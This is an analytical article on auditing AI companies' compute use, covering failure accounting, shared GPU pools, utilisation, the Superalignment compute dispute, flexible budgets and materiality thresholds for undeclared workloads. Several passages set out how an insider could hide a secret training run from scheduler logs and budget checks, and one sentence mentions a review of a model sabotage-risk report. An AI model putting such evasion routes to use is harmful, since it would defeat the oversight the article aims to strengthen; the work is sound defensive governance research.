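Failures would be easier to budget for if engineers could reliably establish what caused each one, but one symptom often has several possible causes. Wan and colleagues examined a month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 chips. In 62 of the incidents, a program had tried to use memory it wasn't entitled to. The infrastructure was at fault in 21 of these and the user's code in 41. Among jobs that hung, 21 cases were due to infrastructure and 5 to code.

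Communication timeouts are similarly ambiguous. A chip raises a timeout when it has waited several minutes for the others to finish a shared operation. Kokolis and colleagues point out that the chip reporting the error may be healthy. The network could be broken, or another chip could be stuck loading data and never have joined the operation.

With enough effort, engineers can identify the causes of far more failures. Of the 678 interruptions to Meta's 32,000-chip job, only 7 have an unknown cause. Salpekar and colleagues also tested their diagnostic tool by injecting about 1,500 faults, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. But silent arithmetic errors and related faults caused 37 of the interruptions, and engineers traced these to seven servers only after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. Few teams would put that much effort into investigating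 a failure in a small experiment.

ByteDance often chooses not to find the exact cause of a failure, because thousands of chips would sit idle during the search. Instead, its system removes a whole group of suspect machines and restarts the job without them. In a 9,600-chip job, the group may have eight machines, of which typically only one or two are faulty. This leaves the company with a list of suspect machines, but an auditor would want to know what caused the failure.

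Past failure rates are an unreliable baseline too. On Meta's larger cluster, the monthly average rose from about 2.5 failures per thousand server-days to about 17.5 within a year. The main cause was a driver bug for a while, and later a few servers with bad network links. At the peak rate, the formula would give the 1,500-server job a ratio of around 0.57, though the approximation is shaky when failures are that frequent. Kokolis and colleagues also noticed that adding a new health check tends to raise the apparent failure rate, because engineers start to see faults that were probably there all along. A company that improves its monitoring may therefore look less reliable.

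Record-keeping adds its own errors. SAKURAONE's operators identified 21 faults in three months, but their incident records were Slack messages, with times too imprecise for Konishi and colleagues to calculate how long repairs took. Lablup counted 23 abnormal endings in its training software and 17 fault events in its hardware monitoring over the same 55 days. These counts measure different things, so someone would have to match the lists event by event, rather than subtract one total from the other, to find out how many endings were unexplained.

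### What reaches the two comparisons

Like the crash at the invented company, failed, cancelled and restarted jobs widen the margin of error in the budget comparison but hardly affect the capacity comparison. A fixed allowance for failures in the budget will be too large in months with few failures and will produce false alarms in months with many.

In a public trace of 17 production clusters, a job's final status matters little for counting chip-hours. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reports that the status is "Unknown" for almost every active job that used chips. Yet in an audit of a restricted part of the trace, execution records matched separate records of delays for all but 108.58 of the 251.88 million GPU-hours. The match shows only that the two sets of records agree, and a job missing from both would go undetected. Over the whole trace, the matched records covered only 58.8% of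 GPU-hours.

Imprecise fault records cause some error, but probably not much. If SAKURAONE's operators had misrecorded the downtime of one eight-chip server by a full day for each of their 21 faults, the total error would be about 4,000 chip-hours, or 0.23% of the cluster's capacity over three months. Network switch faults could affect more than one server, but node restarts resolved ten of the 21 faults, and most faults took only minutes to fix.

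Repairs are a more serious weakness. Engineers test suspect machines by running heavy workloads on them, and Wan and colleagues describe one investigation in which they did so for several days. A machine under test may look much like a working one on a power meter. Anyone who can mark a server as faulty can therefore remove it from the scheduler and use it. When ByteDance removes a group of eight machines because one or two are faulty, it also takes 48 to 56 healthy chips out of service, more than the 42 that the hypothetical insider needed for a month. Those chips would normally return to service once they passed their tests. An auditor should check how long each machine stays under repair and who signed it out.

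The opposite trick also occurs, for innocent reasons. Operators of the cluster that Lablup studied wanted to keep some slow servers out of the big training job, so they assigned small placeholder jobs to them. These jobs occupied one server for 793 of the hours in which the training job ran without it, and another for 447. The scheduler counted this as about 9,900 chip-hours of use. The totals still balance, but the real purpose of the recorded jobs was to keep other jobs away. If an insider ran something substantial on one of those servers, the entry would look the same, and colleagues who believed the machine was faulty would have little reason to ask about it.

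Better fault tolerance may make the job log even less informative. With the method that Salpekar and colleagues propose, a group of chips can fail and rejoin while the job as a whole keeps running. ByteDance's system can replace a job's code without giving up its machines. In either case, the scheduler may show one long, uninterrupted job. Wan and colleagues say that ByteDance stores every code change in a database. An auditor would need that database as well as the log, because the program approved at the start may not be the one that ran for most of the month.

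Failed, cancelled and restarted jobs are common in research, which makes it easier to hide a project under a false label. The hidden job can crash, restart under a new number, run for a week and then be cancelled, and its history will resemble those of the legitimate jobs around it. If its owner exceeds the compute budget, they can plausibly blame repeated hardware faults, and on many clusters nobody could quickly disprove that.

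## How do shared pools and shifting priorities blur who used what?

A team can go far over its compute budget, even without any faults, by using chips that another team has left idle. The scheduler logs who held each chip, but the log doesn't show whose budget the hours should count against. Managers may also have changed their plans since they approved the budget.

### How a shared pool works

In a shared pool, the scheduler guarantees jobs within a team's quota, so it runs them first and doesn't stop them to make room for others. When a team leaves part of its quota unused, the scheduler lends the spare chips to low-priority jobs from other teams. If the first team then submits more work, the scheduler preempts the low-priority jobs and returns the chips. The preempted jobs go back into the queue and later resume from their last checkpoint, if they saved one.

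Real clusters use variations on this scheme. Kokolis and colleagues report that each project on Meta's two research clusters has a quota that caps the chips its members may hold. The scheduler ranks jobs partly by the project's allocation and the job's age. It can preempt a job only after the job has run for two hours, so that even the lowest-priority work makes some progress. No job may run for more than seven days, so a month-long training run appears in the log as at least five jobs, which somebody has to link before comparing the run with its budget.

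Alibaba decides how much to lend by forecasting demand. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFS*, describe its system, which they deployed on a cluster of 10,365 chips. For each organisation that uses the cluster, GFS predicts a range for its high-priority demand over the next hour or more. It then takes a level near the top of the range, which demand should stay below 90% of the time. If an organisation's expected demand is 300 chips with a standard deviation of 30, for example, GFS sets aside about 338. The limit for low-priority jobs is roughly:

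low-priority quota = safety factor × (chips in the cluster − sum of predicted peaks)

The quota also cannot exceed the number of chips that are idle or already on secure loan. GFS lowers the safety factor when it has been preempting too many jobs and raises it when preemptions are rare but jobs are waiting too long.

In the published settings, GFS recalculates this quota every 300 seconds, or 8,640 times in a 30-day month, so an auditor can't compare low-priority use with a single approved number.

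Forecasting seems to make borrowing much less disruptive. Duan and colleagues found that preemption had been ending an average of 49.5% of low-priority runs, and up to 93.5% in the late-morning peak. With GFS, the rate stayed below 10% for every type of chip. But the size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper dates both sets of figures to October 2024.

Preemption can also cause a developer's invoices for rented capacity to show fewer chip-hours than it used. Cloud providers often guarantee a low-priority job a minimum running time, and Duan and colleagues point out that providers can't charge for a job they preempt before that time is up.

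### Borrowing beyond the quota

Suppose three teams at the invented company share all 1,000 of its chips. The training team has a quota of 500, the researchers 300 and the testers 200. For the first ten days of a 30-day month, the training team is waiting for a dataset and uses only 100 chips, so the researchers borrow 350 of the other 400. When the data arrives, the scheduler preempts the jobs running on borrowed chips. For the remaining 20 days, the training team uses its 500 chips and the researchers use their 300. The testers use 200 chips for the first ten days and 150 after that.

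The table shows the month in chip-hours under three ways of charging for the loan.

| Team | Quota | Borrower pays | Nobody pays | Lender pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 360,000 | 264,000 | 264,000 | 348,000 |
| Research | 216,000 | 300,000 | 216,000 | 216,000 |
| Testing | 144,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 720,000 | 684,000 | 600,000 | 684,000 |

If borrowed chip-hours count toward the borrower's usage, each team's figure is the chip-hours it held. The researchers are then 39% over their quota, although they broke no rule and took no chip-hours the training team wanted. If borrowed chip-hours count toward the lender's usage, the training team seems to have used almost its full quota, even though it left more than a quarter unused.

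In the scheduler that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed in *DeepShare*, each team labels its own jobs as guaranteed or best-effort, and only the guaranteed ones count against any quota. By default, a team's best-effort jobs can hold up to twice its quota on top of its guaranteed jobs. A team could therefore hold three times its quota while its account showed it using exactly its quota.

The pool as a whole still balances, but only if the auditor adds up the chip-hours the teams held. They held 684,000, and if 14,000 were idle and 15,000 went on repairs, the residual is the same 7,000 as before. If the auditor instead used the totals charged to quotas, the 84,000 borrowed chip-hours would be missing and the residual would be 91,000, making honest borrowing look like a secret project three times the size of the hypothetical insider's.

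A company can make the team totals meaningful again by recording each loan as a transfer of quota. Moving 84,000 chip-hours from the training team to the researchers leaves the training team with a quota of 276,000, of which it used 264,000, and raises the researchers' quota to the 300,000 they held. The scheduler makes the loans automatically, so it could presumably log the transfers too.

Transfers account for how many chip-hours a team used, but not what it used them for. The insider's 30,000-chip-hour project could run as a low-priority job among the 84,000 borrowed hours. It would have to tolerate preemption, but regular checkpoints would limit the work lost. If it ran when others were away, it wouldn't have to compete for chips. One organisation's demand on the Alibaba cluster fell by 35.7% at weekends. Under DeepShare's rules, the project also wouldn't use up any quota that a colleague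 might miss.

### When one job's failure stops hundreds of others

Large jobs tend to have high priority, so when one fails and restarts, the scheduler may preempt many small jobs to make room for it. Kokolis and colleagues report an extreme case at Meta. A job on 1,024 chips lost a server and restarted 35 times, causing 548 preemptions that affected more than 7,000 chips.

They estimate such losses by assuming that every job saves a checkpoint hourly, and so loses half an hour of work on average when it stops. On that assumption, the 548 preemptions wasted about 3,500 chip-hours. If none of the jobs had saved a checkpoint, the loss would have been at least 14,000 chip-hours, because each job would have lost all its work, which is at least two hours per chip under Meta's rules.

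Even 14,000 chip-hours is only about 0.25% of what Meta's smaller cluster can supply in a month. But the loss falls on teams whose own jobs were working properly, and some may have had to exceed their budgets to repeat the work. Preemptions of this kind also happen outside unusual events, and on the larger cluster they accounted for 16% of all the work lost to hardware failures.

An auditor can check a claim about preemption more easily than one about a mysterious hardware fault, because the scheduler itself carries out and logs each preemption. Kokolis and colleagues used such logs to match preempted jobs with the failed job that displaced them. A team that blames preemption for a 20,000 chip-hour overrun should be able to list the preempted jobs, and the auditor can then check how long each one had run since its last checkpoint.

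### Chips held and chips busy

A job can hold a chip while barely using it. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, measured this on a university cluster of 319 chips, taking a reading every tenth of a second for ten days in autumn 2024. On average, 29% of the chips' processing units were active. Half of the single-chip jobs averaged below 5%. Jobs that never used their chips took up 2.82% of all reserved chip time, mostly in reservations longer than eight hours.

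Wang and colleagues found an even lower average, 19.8%, over a week on a different university cluster of 219 chips. Quotas there were set monthly, but demand changed hourly, so jobs could wait in one team's queue while another team's chips sat idle.

Both are small clusters far from the frontier of AI development. Chemists and chemical engineers reserved about 61% of the chip time that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, and computer scientists only 5%. An AI company has strong reasons to keep its chips busy during a large training run, so its average utilization is probably much higher. Its small experiments may look more like the university jobs, since people often write them quickly and run them once or twice.

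Nvidia's standard command for checking how busy a chip is reports the share of time in which anything is running on it. Sheinberg and colleagues explain that a program using only one of an A100 chip's 108 processing units could register as 100% utilisation. An auditor relying on that figure would wrongly conclude that the chip had no room for other work.

Two programs can often share a chip. Nvidia supplies software that lets them run at the same time, and Wang and colleagues use it in DeepShare to put up to two jobs on each chip. In their simulations, average utilisation was 70.6% with DeepShare, 54.5% with the best existing scheduler that shares chips, and about 40% with schedulers that don't. On the university cluster, Wang and colleagues judged that 41% of the pairs of jobs running at the same time had complementary needs, such as one needing mostly processing and the other mostly memory.

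Sharing makes the capacity comparison unreliable unless the company divides each shared chip-hour between the jobs using it, so that the parts add up to one. Suppose two jobs share 100 chips for ten hours. The chips can supply only 1,000 chip-hours, but without this division the log may record 1,000 for each job. The extra 1,000 lowers the residual and could cancel out 1,000 unrecorded chip-hours elsewhere in the cluster.

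The idle term should include only chips that no job holds. In the quiet month from the first section, recorded jobs took up 570,000 chip-hours. If 2.82% of that time was in jobs that did nothing, activity counters would show about 16,000 idle chip-hours on chips that the scheduler had already assigned. An auditor who counted those hours as both job time and idle time would turn the residual of 7,000 chip-hours into −9,000.

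Unrecorded workloads enlarge the residual unless they run on chips that another job already holds. Somebody with a legitimate job could start a second program on the same chips without going through the scheduler. The log would still show one job holding those chips for the same time, so the second program would add nothing to the residual, however accurately the company counted its chip-hours.

A lot of work could fit into this gap. In the quiet month, the exploratory researchers held 125,000 chip-hours. If their chips were half busy, the unused half would be 62,500 chip-hours, more than twice what the insider needs. Some of it would be unusable, because both programs have to fit in the chip's memory and they slow each other down, which is why DeepShare predicts the slowdown before it allows two jobs to share. A large training run would also be hard to spread over chips that are free only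 in unpredictable bursts. Running copies of a finished model would probably be easier, because each copy can run independently and wait for a free chip.

### Compute promised and compute delivered

Schedulers lend chips by rule and can log each loan, but people who change priorities in meetings and messages may leave no comparable record. The best-known dispute over such a change concerns the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

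The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got anything close to that share. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and between those meetings researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute. The sources said that leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year.

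Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If so, measuring that share in chip-hours would overstate what the team could do. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

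OpenAI has said that it kept its pledge. In 2024, five senators brought up the pledge in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*, which cites Kahn's article. NDTV reported that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it would continue to uphold the 20% promise. By then the team no longer existed, and people have since argued about whether the promise was made to that team or to safety research in general.

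Even an auditor with perfect logs might have been unable to settle this. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or "1% or 2% for the first three years" and most of the rest in the fourth. A team that got 1% to 2% of the compute would have had at most a tenth of what it was owed under the first reading and a fifth to two-fifths under the second, but would have been on schedule under the third. The share also depends on which total is used, because the pledge referred to compute secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity had since tripled, 2% of the new total would have been 6% of the old one.

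Kahn's sources agree that the team got far less than 20% on any natural reading, and the New Yorker's account supports this. That is decent evidence of a broken promise, although it comes mostly from people who had reason to be unhappy with the company. It isn't evidence of a secret project. Executives with authority over the budget gave priority to other work, which is normally within their authority.

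OpenAI changed course much more openly in 2026, announcing on 24 March that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff a week earlier to pause all "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. Sources' *Why OpenAI killed Sora* reports that Simo had praised Sora only seven weeks before the announcement and hinted at bringing its video generation to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had updated Sora's content policies the day before the announcement. It attributes the closure to trade-offs in dividing compute between research, product launches and running existing models for users.

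One reason the company gave was growing demand for compute, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put more weight on research strategy, saying in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models had proved capable of leading to human-level AI. By August, OpenAI had moved compute and staff from Sora and other projects to Codex, its coding agent, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story.

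The spokesperson also said that the Sora research team would continue, working on simulations of the physical world to advance robotics. This kind of change is easy to miss in accounts organised by team, because a team may keep its members, quota and name while its work is no longer what managers had in mind when they approved the budget. With quarterly budgets, the stated purpose could be out of date for up to three months before anyone has to revise it.

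New rules can change how much compute a project needs even when its purpose stays the same. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and introduced safety monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute required. At that rate, a training team with 350,000 approved chip-hours would need 420,000 to finish the same work. Against the old budget, the extra 70,000 would look wasted or diverted.

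### Restating the plan

Management accountants use a flexible budget to deal with plans that change. A bakery that budgeted flour for 1,000 loaves and baked 1,200 should compare the flour it used with the amount that 1,200 loaves need. The flexible budget keeps the approved rate, such as flour per loaf, and applies it to the work that people actually did. (It has nothing to do with OpenAI's "flex" requests.) For compute, the calculation splits an overrun into two parts:

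used − original plan = (used − restated plan) + (restated plan − original plan)

The first bracket shows whether the work took more chip-hours than it should have. The second shows the effect of changing the work.

Suppose the invented company starts a month with its usual 600,000 approved chip-hours. The training team is to train a model on 7 trillion tokens (fragments of text) at 50,000 chip-hours per trillion. The testers are to run 50 rounds of tests at 2,000 chip-hours each. On the 10th, the head of research decides to stop the training at 5 trillion tokens and add 40 rounds of tests. On the 13th, the head of security orders monitoring that adds 20% to the chip-hours needed for the last 2 trillion tokens of the shortened run.

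The restated plan for training is 250,000 chip-hours plus 20,000 for monitoring. The 90 rounds of tests come to 180,000.

| Team | Original plan | Restated plan | Used | Used minus original | Used minus restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 350,000 | 270,000 | 285,000 | −65,000 | +15,000 |
| Exploratory research | 150,000 | 150,000 | 148,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Testing | 100,000 | 180,000 | 182,000 | +82,000 | +2,000 |
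| Total | 600,000 | 600,000 | 615,000 | +15,000 | +15,000 |

Measured against the restated plan, the testers used about as many chip-hours as expected for the work they were asked to do, while the training team used 15,000 more than expected. The original plan would have shown the testers far over budget and the training team under it. Hardware failures might explain the training team's excess, or someone might have run other work under its name, but a manager now at least knows which team to ask.

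The method needs a reliable rate for each kind of work and a unit of work to multiply by that rate. Failures and checkpoint settings affect the rate, so one taken from a bad month would be too high for a good month, and the excess could hide other use. Exploratory research has no unit equivalent to a token or a round of tests, so its plan stays at 150,000 in the table. The restatement would therefore not reveal an insider's project labelled as exploratory.

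Finally, the company has to know when each change took effect and who approved it. If people can add changes after the month ends, someone on the training team could enter an approval backdated to the 20th for another quarter of a trillion tokens. At 60,000 chip-hours per trillion, including monitoring, that would explain away all 15,000 chip-hours. To prevent this, the record system should timestamp each entry when it is made, someone outside the team should approve the change, and the auditor should check the token count against the training run's own records.

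OpenAI's flex requests suggest that this needn't involve much new paperwork. Each request presumably has a date, an amount, a reason and an executive who accepts or refuses it, and the company could keep those details in the same ledger as the job records. Kahn had to rely on anonymous sources to learn who was involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests. Naming the approver gives an auditor someone to question, but it offers less protection when the approver is also the insider, a problem financial auditors call management override.

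## What does the auditor's idea of materiality offer?

The comparisons described so far always leave a difference to explain, such as the 7,000 chip-hours in the invented company's quiet month, or the 15,000 that its training team used beyond the restated plan. Someone has to decide which differences to investigate. Auditors of company accounts make the same decision about money by setting a materiality threshold. Most of their method works just as well in chip-hours, but their usual way of choosing the threshold does not.

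### How auditors decide what matters

Auditors in more than 130 jurisdictions use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), an error or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors may assume that these users know something about business, read the accounts with reasonable care and accept that some figures are estimates. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) takes its test from the Supreme Court, which asks whether a reasonable investor would think that a fact significantly altered the "total mix" of information.

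Neither test produces a number, but auditors need one to plan their work, and the PCAOB requires them to choose a specific amount. They usually start with a percentage of a benchmark. The IAASB's examples are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation, but it leaves the choice to the auditor's judgement. *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (Dwyer, 2022) found that auditors use a wide range of percentages and benchmarks. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed six large firms and found that some permit significantly higher percentages than others.

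Auditors then set a lower working threshold, called performance materiality, because errors that are too small to matter separately may matter together, and they may have missed others. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) uses the term "aggregation risk" for the probability that these errors add up to more than the materiality threshold. The standards set no percentage for the lower threshold. According to the software vendor Fieldguide, most audit seniors would say 75%, but often could not defend that figure.

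The lowest category is errors that are clearly trivial. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), auditors keep a running list of every error they find except these. "Clearly trivial" means much smaller than "immaterial". The error must be inconsequential, both alone and combined with others, by any measure of size, nature or circumstances. An auditor who has any doubt about this must put the error on the list.

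### The same steps in money and in chip-hours

Suppose a manufacturer makes $40 million before tax, and its auditor sets materiality at 5% of that profit. The auditor of the invented AI company sets it at 1% of a month's capacity, because capacity is a gross total, more like revenue or expenses than profit. The percentages in the last two rows are illustrative.

| | Manufacturer, one year | AI company, one month |
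|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $40 million | 720,000 chip-hours |
| Materiality | $2 million | 7,200 chip-hours |
| Performance materiality (75% of materiality) | $1.5 million | 5,400 chip-hours |
| Clearly trivial (5% of materiality) | $100,000 | 360 chip-hours |

The manufacturer's auditor finds a $900,000 sale that the company entered twice. This is a factual misstatement because nobody can dispute it. The auditor also thinks that managers set aside $500,000 too little for warranty claims, which is a judgemental misstatement. The auditor then samples $10 million of the company's $80 million of purchases and finds that the company recorded $50,000 too little. Scaling this up to all purchases gives a projected misstatement of $400,000.

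All three errors overstate profit, by $1.8 million in total. That is below the $2 million threshold, but leaves room for only $200,000 of errors the auditor missed. The auditor therefore asks the company to correct its accounts. If the company removes the duplicate sale, the remaining $900,000 of error is well within the working threshold.

The AI company's auditor starts with the quiet month's residual of 7,000 chip-hours, which is already above performance materiality. Machine records prove that 3,000 of them went on reboots that nobody logged. The auditor judges that technicians underestimated repair time by 1,500. Clock errors account for 180 chip-hours in a sample of one server in ten, or a projected 1,800 across the cluster. That leaves 700 chip-hours unexplained, about as much as one chip supplies in a month, which go on the list but don't justify a major investigation. If the insider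 had run the 30,000-chip-hour project outside the log, the auditor would have had 30,700 unexplained chip-hours, more than four times the materiality threshold.

That result depends heavily on the auditor's choices, though. The insider's project would be immaterial if the threshold were 5% of monthly capacity (36,000 chip-hours) or 1% of annual capacity (87,600 chip-hours).

### What carries over

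Auditors are used to accounts that contain estimates. Casper and colleagues compare a developer's compute estimates to "fair value" estimates of an asset's worth, and suggest that regulators publish tolerable margins of error. They would also require the developer to document and justify each estimate. An auditor could apply the same rule to the repair hours and checkpoint losses in a compute ledger.

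Auditors can't check everything, so they check a sample and project the results to the whole. That would work for recorded jobs but not for unrecorded ones, because a job missing from the log can't turn up in a sample of the log. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with unrecorded debts, so they look for them in evidence from outside the ledger.

The auditor also has to record the thresholds and the reasons for any later change. Without such a record, a company's staff who found 15,000 unexplained chip-hours might be tempted to claim that the tolerance had always been 20,000.

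The accounting definition of a misstatement also fits well. It includes items a company has left out or put in the wrong category, which correspond to unrecorded and misdescribed workloads. Auditors also treat an error as a possible sign of a wider problem. If an administrator started one job outside the scheduler because the controls had broken down, there may be other such jobs, and the auditor should look for them even if the first was small.

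### A percentage of a very large fleet

A percentage threshold makes sense for investors, because a $2 million error changes the value of a large company's shares less than a small one's. But the harm a secret model could do does not depend on how many other chips its developer has.

| Chips in fleet | 1% of annual capacity | Equivalent workload |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87,600 chip-hours | Almost three of the insider's projects |
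| 100,000 | 8.76 million chip-hours | 3,000 chips running for four months |
| 1,000,000 | 87.6 million chip-hours | Two-thirds of a training run of 10²⁶ operations |

The amount in the middle row is already as large as the secret projects that Baker and colleagues want treaty inspectors to catch. At 5%, the largest fleet's tolerance would cover more than three of the 10²⁶-operation runs.

The threshold should therefore depend on what a workload could do. The company would list the workloads that nobody should be able to run in secret, estimate the fewest chip-hours each would need, and set materiality at the lowest estimate. Suppose its security staff estimate that training a dangerous model from scratch would take at least 10 million chip-hours, running enough copies of an existing model for a harmful project would take 500,000, and retraining an existing model to serve a hidden purpose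 would take 20,000. The threshold would then be 20,000 chip-hours, regardless of how many chips the company has. It should apply to a project's total use, even if an insider spreads that use over many months.

The IAASB recognises that the main users of public-sector accounts are often legislators and regulators, whose decisions may not be economic ones. A developer's board, employees, officials and safety institutes would likewise use a compute ledger to find out whether anyone is misusing the machines. Auditors can also set lower materiality thresholds for sensitive parts of the accounts, such as managers' pay or deals with people connected to the company. A developer could do the same for any job that opens the files of its most capable model.

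Estimating the harm is the hard part. The three figures above are invented, and a real company would struggle to defend its own. Casper and colleagues note that modest further development can substantially change what a highly capable model can do, so the lowest figure could be very low, and it will fall as methods improve. They recommend revising regulatory thresholds every three to six months, which seems a sensible interval here too. Even a rough estimate of the harm is more useful than an exact percentage that doesn't measure it.

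### Small errors made on purpose

In 1998 Arthur Levitt, chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that some companies abused percentage thresholds by deliberately recording errors just inside the ceiling and then excusing them as immaterial. "Materiality is not a bright line cutoff of three or five percent," he said, as quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

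His staff responded with the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule. In its main example, errors overstate a company's income by 4%, and the managers and auditor consider this acceptable because no item is out by more than 5%. The staff disagreed, accepting a percentage as a first step but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances. A small error may be material if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit, raises managers' bonuses, affects compliance with regulations or conceals an unlawful transaction.

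The staff were particularly wary of intentional errors. Intent doesn't automatically make an error material, but it can be strong evidence of materiality, since managers who falsify a figure presumably believe the true one would matter to somebody. The same inference works for compute. A researcher who forgets to label a 300-chip-hour test has probably made a harmless mistake, but one who disguises 300 chip-hours of work on the company's best model probably expects someone to object.

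British auditors must disclose performance materiality in their reports, according to the FRC's *Snapshot 2 Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits*. This helps investors judge how closely the auditor looked. But if a compute auditor disclosed its tolerance in the same way, an insider would learn how many chip-hours they could take without exceeding it.

Competent financial auditors don't judge materiality by percentage alone. They also consider the nature of an error, and they have separate procedures for fraud. Under the IAASB's fraud standard, even a tiny fraud by senior management is ordinarily material.

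This reply helps in deciding how to treat a small hidden workload once somebody has found it, but it helps less with finding one. Both the IAASB and the PCAOB concede that it isn't practical to design tests for errors that are material only because of their nature. The PCAOB even requires auditors to state in the engagement letter, which sets out the terms of the audit, that the audit isn't designed to detect immaterial fraud. Finding a small hidden workload therefore depends on the auditor's fraud procedures.

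### When the approver is the insider

Those procedures are aimed especially at management override, in which senior people bypass controls that otherwise seem to work. The IAASB revised its fraud standard in 2025. The new text, available as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), explains that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can often alter the records or set aside the controls that would stop anyone else. Auditors must treat override as a fraud risk at every company, even if they trust the people in charge.

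Several of the techniques it lists would work on a compute ledger. Managers may record fictitious entries, change the assumptions behind an estimate, or alter reports that would draw attention to improper activity. They may also exploit weak controls over event logs, such as by changing how the software works or using a shared login that hides who did what. An insider could do much the same with a shared administrator account on the scheduler.

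The revision takes effect for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB's fact sheet *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) describes stronger requirements for testing ledger entries and making audit procedures unpredictable. Auditors must also find out how the company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one. They must learn enough about any suspected fraud they come across to judge its effect on the audit, and may drop the matter only if it is clearly inconsequential.

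An executive at the invented company approves both the compute budgets and the exceptions to them. On the 18th of the month, the executive adds 20,000 chip-hours to the exploratory allocation, citing a promising result, and has a trusted subordinate use them to retrain a model for a private purpose. The scheduler logs the job, the residual doesn't change, and the team finishes within its revised budget. Strictly speaking, the executive hasn't bypassed any control, because approving exceptions is part of the executive's role. The budget comparison doesn't catch the misuse because the executive set the figure that the auditor compares usage against.

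An auditor could adapt the fraud procedures to this case. Financial auditors test ledger entries, especially those made at the end of a period, and ask the staff who process them whether anything looked odd. A compute auditor would do the same for budget changes, exceptions and manual edits to job records, starting from a complete list taken directly from the system. Financial auditors also ask whether an unusual transaction had a believable business reason. A compute auditor would ask what the 20,000 chip-hours produced, and look at it. Finally, financial auditors compare past estimates with what happened later. The same comparison here would expose an executive who keeps approving generous allowances for failures that don't occur.

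Inspecting a few jobs each week without warning would also help, because the checks don't depend on a job's size or whether its budget balanced. But the subordinate may produce convincing results for the auditor, and the IAASB warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. A simpler safeguard is to require a second signature on every exception, from someone who doesn't report to the first signatory.

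### Who the auditor answers to

None of this works if the executive can dismiss the auditor or choose what the auditor sees. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how developers of the most advanced models could avoid that. Internal audit is a department that checks a company's controls and reports directly to its board. To keep an in-house team independent, the researchers would separate it from the product and safety teams and make sure its incentives don't depend on developing or releasing models. Auditors who come from technical teams would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they recently helped design.

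Even so, outsiders may doubt that an in-house team can audit its own company impartially. A fully outsourced team looks more independent, but it requires more outside access to the company's secrets, and it has a conflict of interest if the same firm also sells the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists for particular audits.

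Gomez and colleagues include override controls in audits of governance, and logging and secure compute in audits of technical systems. A compute reconciliation needs both kinds of audit. An audit of governance alone might confirm that two people had signed every exception without noticing that an administrator could delete jobs from the log. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had documented its risks and incident procedures but hadn't patched known weaknesses.

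Outside specialists also need to see the evidence for themselves. When the research group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to questions about detailed assumptions. This approach protects sensitive information, as Gomez and colleagues point out, but it would work poorly for a compute audit because the people answering might be the ones who keep the logs.

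Timing is also a difficulty. Annual audits are standard for high-risk areas in most industries, but an insider could start and finish a month-long job between two of them. Gomez and colleagues suggest supplementing periodic audits with continuous, automated ones, despite the cost of building them. Scheduler logs seem well suited to this because software can already read them.

Reporting to the board protects the auditor only if the board is willing to act against the executive. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Schuett, who doubted that internal auditors could easily stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. The revised fraud standard requires auditors to tell the board about suspected fraud by management, unless everyone on the board also helps to manage the company. Auditors must then work out whether the law requires or allows them to report it to an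 outside authority.

### What matters and what the books can show

The materiality threshold is the size at which an undeclared workload would matter, and it depends on the harm the workload could do. The detection threshold is the size of the smallest undeclared workload that a comparison would reveal with a stated probability, at a stated rate of false alarms. It depends on how much the records vary when everyone is honest, and is not necessarily lower than the materiality threshold.

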